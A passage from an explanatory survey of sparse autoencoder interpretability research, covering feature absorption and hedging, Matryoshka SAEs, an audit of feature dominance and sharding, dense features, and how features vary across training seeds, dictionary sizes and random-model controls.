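$$80 \sin^2\theta + 20\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

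The minimum is at about 13 degrees:

| Direction of the feature | Error on each other S word | Error on each "snake" | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" only | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Tilted 13° towards "snake" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 15.3 |

A small error on every word adds less to the loss than a large error on a few words, because the loss squares each error. The resulting feature contains about a quarter as much "snake" as "starts with S". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found the same proportion when they trained a one-feature SAE on artificial data in which the child feature accompanied the parent feature 20% of the time.

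Hedging distorts ablations too. Ablating this feature on "sand" would remove "starts with S", but it would also subtract some of the "snake" direction, which the activation for "sand" never contained. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the feature fires on the same words whether or not it includes part of the "snake" direction.

Hedging can happen even when neither concept implies the other. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. If they tend to occur together, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent hedging. In both cases, SAEs with enough features for both concepts learned them correctly.

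Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that one of the new features now represented, the old feature's direction should move away from that part. They compared this movement with movement along random directions, using Gemma-2-2B SAEs that had between 128 and 65,536 features. Every SAE they tested showed some hedging, and it was much stronger in those with 4,096 features or fewer.

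In one case, they added a single feature, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly in such links. One would expect hedging between features related in this way.

A merged feature isn't always a mistake, however. Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge correlated concepts, and then an SAE that merges them describes the model correctly. With the artificial data, the researchers can tell whether a merged feature is a mistake only because they chose the concepts themselves.

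### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary but require smaller parts of it to work on their own. Their main dictionary has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors:

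$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "snake" is not. If "starts with S" fires on "snake", the smallest dictionary misses only $c$, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the dictionary misses both directions and the error is 2. Not firing now increases the error because the smallest dictionary has no "snake" feature to make up for it.

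Bussmann and colleagues compared these SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens so that the number of active features can vary from token to token. At an average of 40 active features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

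Training took about 50% longer with five levels. The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption allows good reconstruction from few features.

Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. In a 300-feature dictionary, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a feature for female names that still fired on "Lily".

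But the smallest level of a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. In the example with 100 S words, a level that has a feature for "starts with S" but not for "snake" can reduce its error from 20 to 15.3 by mixing some "snake" into the "starts with S" feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore say that the method reduces absorption but increases hedging.

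They propose balancing absorption against hedging. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the direction that the parent's feature reads, and hedging adds some, so the two effects could cancel out in the right proportion. To do this, they give the inner levels less weight in the loss. On artificial data with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

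In Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting and on two other tests of how well features isolate concepts. It also kept absorption low. Higher multipliers did better on a related test, which removes misleading correlations from a classifier, and they could not explain why. They show that a single weight per level can't always cancel both effects, because different concepts need different weights.

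By 2026, Matryoshka training had moved from research prototypes into a major public collection. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, combines Matryoshka training with JumpReLU. On SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs in Gemma-2-2B, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The paper adds that the method does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

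The evidence for the improvement comes largely from the first-letter metric, which doesn't detect partial absorption. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench, did not cover that metric, so its noise level remains unclear. A drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too large to be noise, but smaller differences between designs are harder to interpret. The nesting also builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, finding general and specific features in a Matryoshka SAE is not evidence that the model organises its concepts the same way.

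## An audit of more than 600 sparse autoencoders

A first-letter feature is easy to test because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. Most features can't be checked this way, so researchers usually use language models to judge them. An explainer model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and a judge model uses the description to predict how the feature behaves on other passages. Researchers treat accurate predictions as evidence that the feature is monosemantic.

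*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a feature fires on "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The explainer happens to see only passages about Socrates, so it describes a Socrates feature. If the judge then gets 100 random tokens, neither name will be among them 99% of the time. In that case, the judge correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any of them, and the incomplete description gets a perfect score.

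Many tests avoid this by including passages on which the feature does fire. SAEBench, for example, mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones. But a longer description could name both triggers and predict perfectly when the feature fires. Zhang and Wang point out that the score reflects how well someone can describe a feature, not how many concepts it represents.

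### Dominance and the ranking test

Most evaluations also give every feature equal weight, although a few features account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on a token. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i(x)$ on token $x$, its dominance there is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total feature activation. If three features fire at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. A feature's mean dominance is the average over many tokens. The dictionaries contain thousands of features, and in the median SAE the ten that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation. A dominant feature isn't necessarily important, because dominance doesn't measure the effect on the model's output.

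Their test, called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), has four steps:

1. Sort the features by mean dominance, divide them into four quarters, and sample 20 from each.
2. Give the explainer the 20 passages with the strongest activations and ask for a description of at most 15 words. The limit discourages lists of unrelated triggers.
3. Give the judge the description and three other passages, on which the feature has high, middle and low activation. The judge ranks them without seeing the values.
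4. Repeat this for 20 questions, and record how often the judge gets the exact order. Guessing would score about 17%, because three passages have six possible orders.

Mistral-7B, a small open model, was both explainer and judge. Its descriptions averaged about 23 words despite the limit.

The test covers only features that fire in at least 80 passages, and a typical run scans 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature would fire about three times in that much text, so the audit would leave it out.

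### A small gap between dominant features and the rest

The audit covered more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. The judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the other three quarters. This difference of 2.3 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. Even for the less dominant features, the judge was wrong more than a third of the time, an error rate much larger than the gap between the two groups.

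The gap depended on the SAE's design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters | Difference (points) | Active features as a share of activation dimensions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% | −5.9 | 5% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 65.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 70.2% | −3.2 | 21% |
| ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% | −1.1 | 33% |
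| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% | +1.7 | 127% |

(P-anneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.)

The differences for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that these SAEs weren't sparse enough, since a single feature can't easily dominate when hundreds fire at once. When they trained SAEs on artificial data with better control over sparsity, all 15 JumpReLU SAEs showed a significant difference but only three of 15 Gated ones did, so the explanation fits JumpReLU better than Gated.

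The result also depended on the base model. The dominant quarter scored 6.3 points lower in SAEBench's Pythia SAEs but 2.7 points higher in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small.

### Checking the gap

On a panel of 28 SAEs, the gap was 4.5 points with the usual 15-word instruction and 4.8 points with a 60-word one, so the short descriptions did not cause it. Dominant features also fire more often, but a gap of about 2 points remained when they were compared with features that fire about as often.

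The choice of language model affected the size of the gap much more than its direction. Zhang and Wang tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer, judge or both on six SAEs. Dominant features did worse every time, with an average gap that ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. These six SAEs aren't typical, though, because their gap was already large, at 11.3 points, with Mistral in both roles.

Results from larger models were mixed. The dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% for Qwen3-8B, 50% for Qwen3-14B and 42% for Qwen3-32B. Chance alone would give 50%, so there is no sign of a general gap in the Qwen models.

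Researchers can test SAEs without a language model by using artificial data, in which they know which concepts are present. In one such test, a feature scores 1 if it fires only when a particular concept is present, and about 0 if it fires regardless of the concept. Dominant features averaged 0.08 to 0.09 and the others 0.10 to 0.11, depending on the size of the dictionary. Dominant features scored lower, as expected, but both groups were so far from 1 that these SAEs provide little evidence about well-separated features.

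A feature can also have a low ranking score without mixing concepts. One dominant feature scored zero with a description about XML tags and their attributes, which sounds like a single concept. The description may be correct about when the feature fires but not explain why it fires more strongly on one tag than another. Another dominant feature scored 0.9 even though its description covered conjunctions, prepositions and modal verbs.

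A comparison on two SAEs fits this interpretation. The gaps in the ranking test were 11.8 and 9.5 points, but they disappeared when the judge only had to say whether the feature fired. Zhang and Wang conclude that the yes-or-no test misses a problem. The results could also mean that descriptions of dominant features are as good as other descriptions at predicting when a feature fires, but worse at predicting how strongly it fires.

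### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang also looked for pairs of features that write nearly the same direction. They count a pair as redundant if the cosine similarity of the two directions is at least 0.7. In the median SAE, dominant features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs are examples of what they call feature sharding. The two features write similar directions but fire in different contexts. Suppose a model has one direction for colour. Instead of learning one colour feature, an SAE might learn one that fires for colours near gendered words and another that fires for colours in a particular grammatical role. Only one fires at a time, so the number of active features stays low, and the reconstruction doesn't suffer. The usual training loss therefore does nothing to discourage sharding. (Absorption differs in that a general feature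 stays silent on a specific case.)

The main example is a pair of features from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessive forms such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions, which determine when they fire, have a similarity of only 0.21. On a set of 192 texts, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. The Jaccard index of their firing positions is $7/366$, or 0.019.

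To compare their effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 prompts such as "The committee's primary" and kept the 18 on which neither feature was active at the last token. They then added each feature's direction to the residual stream there, at equal strength, and measured the logit of "aim" as the next word:

| | Feature for "the" | Feature for possessives |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the logit of "aim" | +0.556 | +0.611 |
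| Prompts where the logit rose | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

Together they raised the logit by 0.47 more, on average, than two control features that fired about as often but wrote unrelated directions. This is good evidence that the two features can push the model the same way. But the researchers chose "aim" after exploring the features' effects, and one word doesn't show that the effects match in general. A cosine similarity of 0.74 also allows for differences, so the second feature could carry information about possession as well as whatever the two share.

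Sharding affects attribution, which credits whichever feature fires. An analysis would credit the first feature in a sentence with "the" and the second in a sentence with "whose". An analyst who labels features by where they fire would report two causes, even if the model uses the same signal in both sentences. Ablating only the first feature would make the signal look important after "the" and irrelevant after "whose". Like absorption, sharding could also make feature circuits overlap less between prompts.

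Clear cases seem to be uncommon, since only about 3% of redundant pairs both had different encoder directions and rarely fired together. Separate firing alone is weak evidence, because 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar decoder directions fired at mostly separate positions, compared with about 22% of redundant pairs.

GPT-5.6 Sol also read passages for redundant pairs that fire separately, without being told which pairs were redundant. It found two versions of one broader concept in 13.3% of the redundant pairs, compared with 3.3% of control pairs. More than half the pairs in each group had too little evidence to judge. In one positive case, one feature was for "they" and the other was for "he" and "she". An analyst might want to keep those two apart, so sharding isn't always a defect.

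### Polysemous words

Another test measures whether an SAE can distinguish two meanings of one word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. Half the pairs use the word in the same sense and half in different senses, such as "space" for outer space and for a gap between teeth. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues ran both sentences through GPT-2 small and compared the SAE feature that fired most strongly on the word in each. Ideally, the feature is the same in both sentences if the word's meaning is the same, and different otherwise.

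Accuracy improved with wider dictionaries but levelled off when they had about 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. JumpReLU and TopK are newer designs meant to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, so a better trade-off doesn't necessarily help separate meanings.

Minegishi and colleagues also report that SAEs separate different senses more clearly in deeper layers and in the output of attention. They measured this by specificity, the share of different-sense pairs whose top features differ. They found that an SAE with random activations gets the maximum specificity, because its top feature nearly always changes, whatever the words mean. SAEs trained on attention outputs had high specificity but a low F1 score, which could mean that their top features change too easily.

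The strongest feature may also be unrelated to the word's meaning. For "space" in the astronomical sense, the strongest feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, it promoted the endings of "balloons" and "ballistics", so it was probably responding to the word's spelling. The test also covers only features that mix senses of the same word. An SAE could have separate features for the two senses of "space" and still have a single feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles.

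### Concept separability

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with the base model's activation values, which it calls neurons. The concepts were the categories in five labelled datasets, such as parts of speech or types of news story. For each category, the researchers took the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation, then checked how many were the same in every category. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap fell from about 38% in the base model to 18% in an SAE with about 16,000 features, so the SAE features were less mixed but still far from fully separate.

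They then compared how strongly each unit fires on each concept, not only whether it does. If $f_i$ is the distribution of a unit's activations on concept $i$, $M$ the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ the entropy, the unit's separability is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Averaged over units, the scores for Gemma-2-2B were:

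| Dataset | Base model | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAEs did better on every dataset, but the score probably favours them. A unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a rare feature that fires only once scores 1, and wide SAEs have many rare features. A feature that mixes concepts can also score high. If "Socrates" always activated a feature at 5 to 6 and "Los Angeles" at 1 to 2, the feature would score 1 on those two concepts.

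Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove concepts from the model. When they dampened each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, SAEs did better than the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole features to zero, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40. Separability is therefore much less useful for ordinary ablation, which treats every activation of a feature alike.

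### Features that fire on many tokens

A feature that is hard to describe may still reflect something real in the model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these dense features are a by-product of training, and some have added penalties to remove them.

Sun and colleagues removed every direction that the dense features wrote from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of other features instead, the dense ones came back. So dense features depend on particular directions in the model's activations, and training alone doesn't produce them. (The next section covers whether features in general recur when training is repeated.)

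Many dense features come in pairs that write opposite directions. An SAE feature cannot have a negative activation, so representing a quantity that goes both ways takes two features. The researchers identified several kinds:

- Position features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the logits of next tokens that start with a given letter.
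- Some features write directions that barely affect which token comes next, and a few of these help control how confident the prediction is.
- Meaningful-word features fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but not on words such as "the".
- A pair of features mostly reproduces the direction along which activations vary most.

An explainer could easily miss some of these. Passages that activate an alphabet feature may have little in common, because the feature concerns the next token. It is hard to infer a description such as "words after which R is likely" from the passages alone.

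Context-binding features, whose meanings seem to change from text to text, are the hardest to label. In one text, a pair of these features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature or the other and asked a language model to judge which topic the continuation matched. For the pairs that worked best, the answer was unclear 2 to 5% of the time when the judge saw examples from the same text, but 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These features may act as slots for whatever the text is currently about, but the researchers can't rule out that the features have a fixed meaning too abstract to recognise.

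If these features are slots, the model uses them, but they are not monosemantic in the usual sense. A low description score would then be correct, and penalising dense features during training could remove something the model uses. An analyst could still study such a feature's effect within one text, but a label based on that text would be wrong for the next.

This explains only some dense features. Sun and colleagues accounted for fewer than half of them and suspect that others are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts. Frequent firing alone also doesn't explain the gap in Zhang and Wang's audit, since the gap remained when they compared features that fire at similar rates.

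## Training the sparse autoencoder again

Zhang and Wang graded the features of finished dictionaries. But an SAE starts from random weights, and training it again with a different random seed produces a different dictionary. If a feature appears in only one of the two, any circuit that contains it depends partly on the seed. (A later section covers attempts to carry a whole graph from one seed to another.)

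### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on an MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

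The two SAEs trained on the Pythia block shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these orphan features were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. A feature without a counterpart is therefore not necessarily noise, and a single run probably misses some interpretable features. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

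The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features have stopped changing. A feature's closest match in the other SAE can also be a poor one. In one pair with moderate similarity, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

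### Changing the dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the feature overlapped with something the smaller SAE already contained.

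Features whose decoder similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually improved reconstruction. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 such features relative to the 768-feature one, including a feature for "make sure". Many of the larger dictionary's other features were variations on features in the smaller one.

Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only the "blue square" feature fires. Training favours the nine-feature arrangement because it is sparser, although the model may store colour and shape separately. Unlike absorption, this merging can happen when neither concept implies the other.

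To break down such features, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a feature like the Einstein one may contain information that its parts don't capture.

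Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed concept directions, and certain other conditions hold, a dictionary recovers the most common concepts first, and larger dictionaries keep them and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector and don't generate text. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

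They theorize that small dictionaries cause some mixed features. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers robot franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for the electrical devices and the robots.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 70% result covers about 2,900 features, 2% of the largest dictionary, so many rarer features could still be unstable. Peng and colleagues also allowed more features to fire in their larger dictionaries, while Leask and colleagues had about 35 to 44 active features at every size. In one of the embedding models, the feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. This decline disappeared when smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features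 causes some feature splitting.

### Features that reappear

Comparing two runs gives each feature a yes or no. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for their initial weights. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could fire on a token. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

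$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction that feature $j$ writes in the $k$-th other SAE. A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 other SAEs scores 0.8.

The average was about 0.75, but relatively few features fell between the two extremes. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if it scores at most 0.05. The average is not directly comparable with the 42% above, partly because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

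To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, they removed random sets of each from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for each stable one because unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. Stable features also reach higher activations, which probably explains some of the difference.

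The two groups also have different descriptions. A typical unstable feature fires on words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one on the phrase "no longer". Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 identified its group correctly 88% of the time.

However, the unstable features are not random, because the main directions they span in one run also accurately describe the unstable features of other runs. The shared region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions, so only agreement beyond that is evidence of a shared region.

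### One plane, two pairs of features

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often divide the same region along different axes, and they call this basis ambiguity. Suppose part of an activation lies in a plane, where its horizontal coordinate is never negative and its vertical coordinate is always at least as large. The first run learns feature A, pointing right, and feature B, pointing up. The second run learns C, pointing up and to the right, and D, pointing up and to the left. Either pair can reconstruct every such activation exactly. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so both pairs are equally good.

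Now take an activation that is 1 across and 2 up, and suppose that the logit difference rises by the sum of the two coordinates, which is 3:

| Run | Feature | Activation | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (right) | 1 | +1 |
| First | B (up) | 2 | +2 |
| Second | C (up and right) | 2.12 | +3 |
| Second | D (up and left) | 0.71 | 0 |

An analyst with the first dictionary would name B as the main cause, with some help from A. An analyst with the second would name C as the only cause. Ablation would confirm both accounts, because removing B lowers the logit difference by 2 and removing C lowers it by 3. Yet the model did the same thing both times. Removing a whole pair has the same effect in either dictionary, so a claim about the plane would survive a change of seed while a claim about one feature would not. (C has a similarity of 0.71 to both A and B, so it would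 narrowly pass the 0.7 test. With more dimensions, the directions can be further apart.)

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to check that this mechanism can produce unstable features. Of 100 concepts, 80 had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The explanation therefore works in principle, but the researchers don't claim that it covers every unstable feature in GPT-2.

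An L1 penalty can break such ties because it depends on how strongly the features fire. In the example, the activations add up to 3 for A and B and 2.83 for C and D, but a dictionary with B and C would need only 2.41. This may help explain why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable in GPT-2:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
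|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The more stable designs reconstruct the activations less well. More training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. For TopK, that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also varies widely between models, from 0.5% in one Gemma-2 2B dictionary to 47% in one for Pythia-160M.

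One remedy is to train several SAEs, pool their features, remove near-duplicates, and build a new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its features had somewhat better descriptions.

A feature that reappears can still be wrong, though. Absorption comes from the training loss, so the same absorbed feature could appear with every seed, much as the fragments of name order that Makelov and colleagues found tended to recur.

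### Features for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million public features from six models for the simplest kind of monosemantic feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These features are rare. GPT-2 small had 364 among about 295,000, and 331 of those were in the first layer.

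The causal tests used features whose decoder direction was close to the model's embedding of one particular word. Each test ablated the feature wherever it fired and measured the change in that word's logit. The controls were ablations of other features with similar activation strengths. Ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layer conditions, across seven combinations of model and SAE family.

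Significant effects can still be very small. The median drop was 0.0024 for Gemma Scope features in Gemma-2-2B and 0.37 for Llama Scope features in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Gemma-2 models, effects on the word's logit tended to be larger in deeper layers.

Two further measures separated the SAE families. The first is the recovery rate, based on a logit-lens reading in the same layer immediately after the ablation. The word counts as recovered if its rank is no more than twice its rank before the ablation. A high recovery rate means that the rest of the residual stream still carries the word. The second measure is the number of layers that Cho and colleagues call anchored, meaning that an ablation there significantly changes the logit-lens reading for the word in at least one later layer.

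| Model | SAE family | Recovery | Anchored layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 71% | 25 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 62% | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 91% | 24 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68% | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 98% | 10 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 96% | 11 of 32 |

They conclude that Llama Scope features are locally redundant, while those of the other families are causally anchored. The experiments tested Llama Scope only on the last two models and the other families only on Gemma models, so the gap could come from the models instead of the SAEs. In the abstract, however, they describe it as a difference on the same base model. "Redundant" is an odd description of the Llama-3.1-8B features, since removing them lowered the word's final logit more than in any other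 combination.

Comparisons within one model are better evidence about the SAEs, and they show smaller differences. Across 627 matched feature pairs in the two smaller Gemma models, BatchTopK features affected later layers nearly twice as much as Gemma Scope features did. Recovery was almost the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered its logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

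Cho and colleagues also compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal width on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing JumpReLU features moved the word an average of 311 places in the ranking, compared with 200 for TopK features. But the average change in the logit was about −0.04 for JumpReLU, no larger than for most of the TopK SAEs. Among the TopK SAEs, it was −0.15 with 25 active features and −0.04 with 100. Changing only the number of active features in training can therefore change a feature's measured effect about fourfold, even for the same word, layer and model.

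### Random transformers

A feature that responds to one word may be weak evidence of what the model has learned, because even an untrained transformer turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They then tested descriptions of 100 features from each SAE by asking a judge model whether marked tokens activated the feature.

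In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in small models. A further control replaced every token in a trained model's input with a new random vector, so that repeated words no longer shared a vector. Scores then fell almost to chance. A high score therefore requires some structure in the activations, but that structure doesn't have to come from training.

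Heap and colleagues offer a milder interpretation, that the SAEs correctly describe the simple computation a random network performs. Language is already sparse, since most words are absent from any given text, and random layers may preserve that sparsity. They also found a difference the scores did not capture. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

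Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable features, those that reappear when the SAE is trained again, was much smaller than in the trained GPT-2, although many features still had high description scores. Reappearance therefore distinguishes the two models more clearly than description scores do, and the large stable group in the trained GPT-2 depends on something the model learned.

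### Random dictionaries

The other control keeps the trained model and restricts the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random initial values and trained the rest. In a third version, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. The tests used layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The headline comparison was:

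| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
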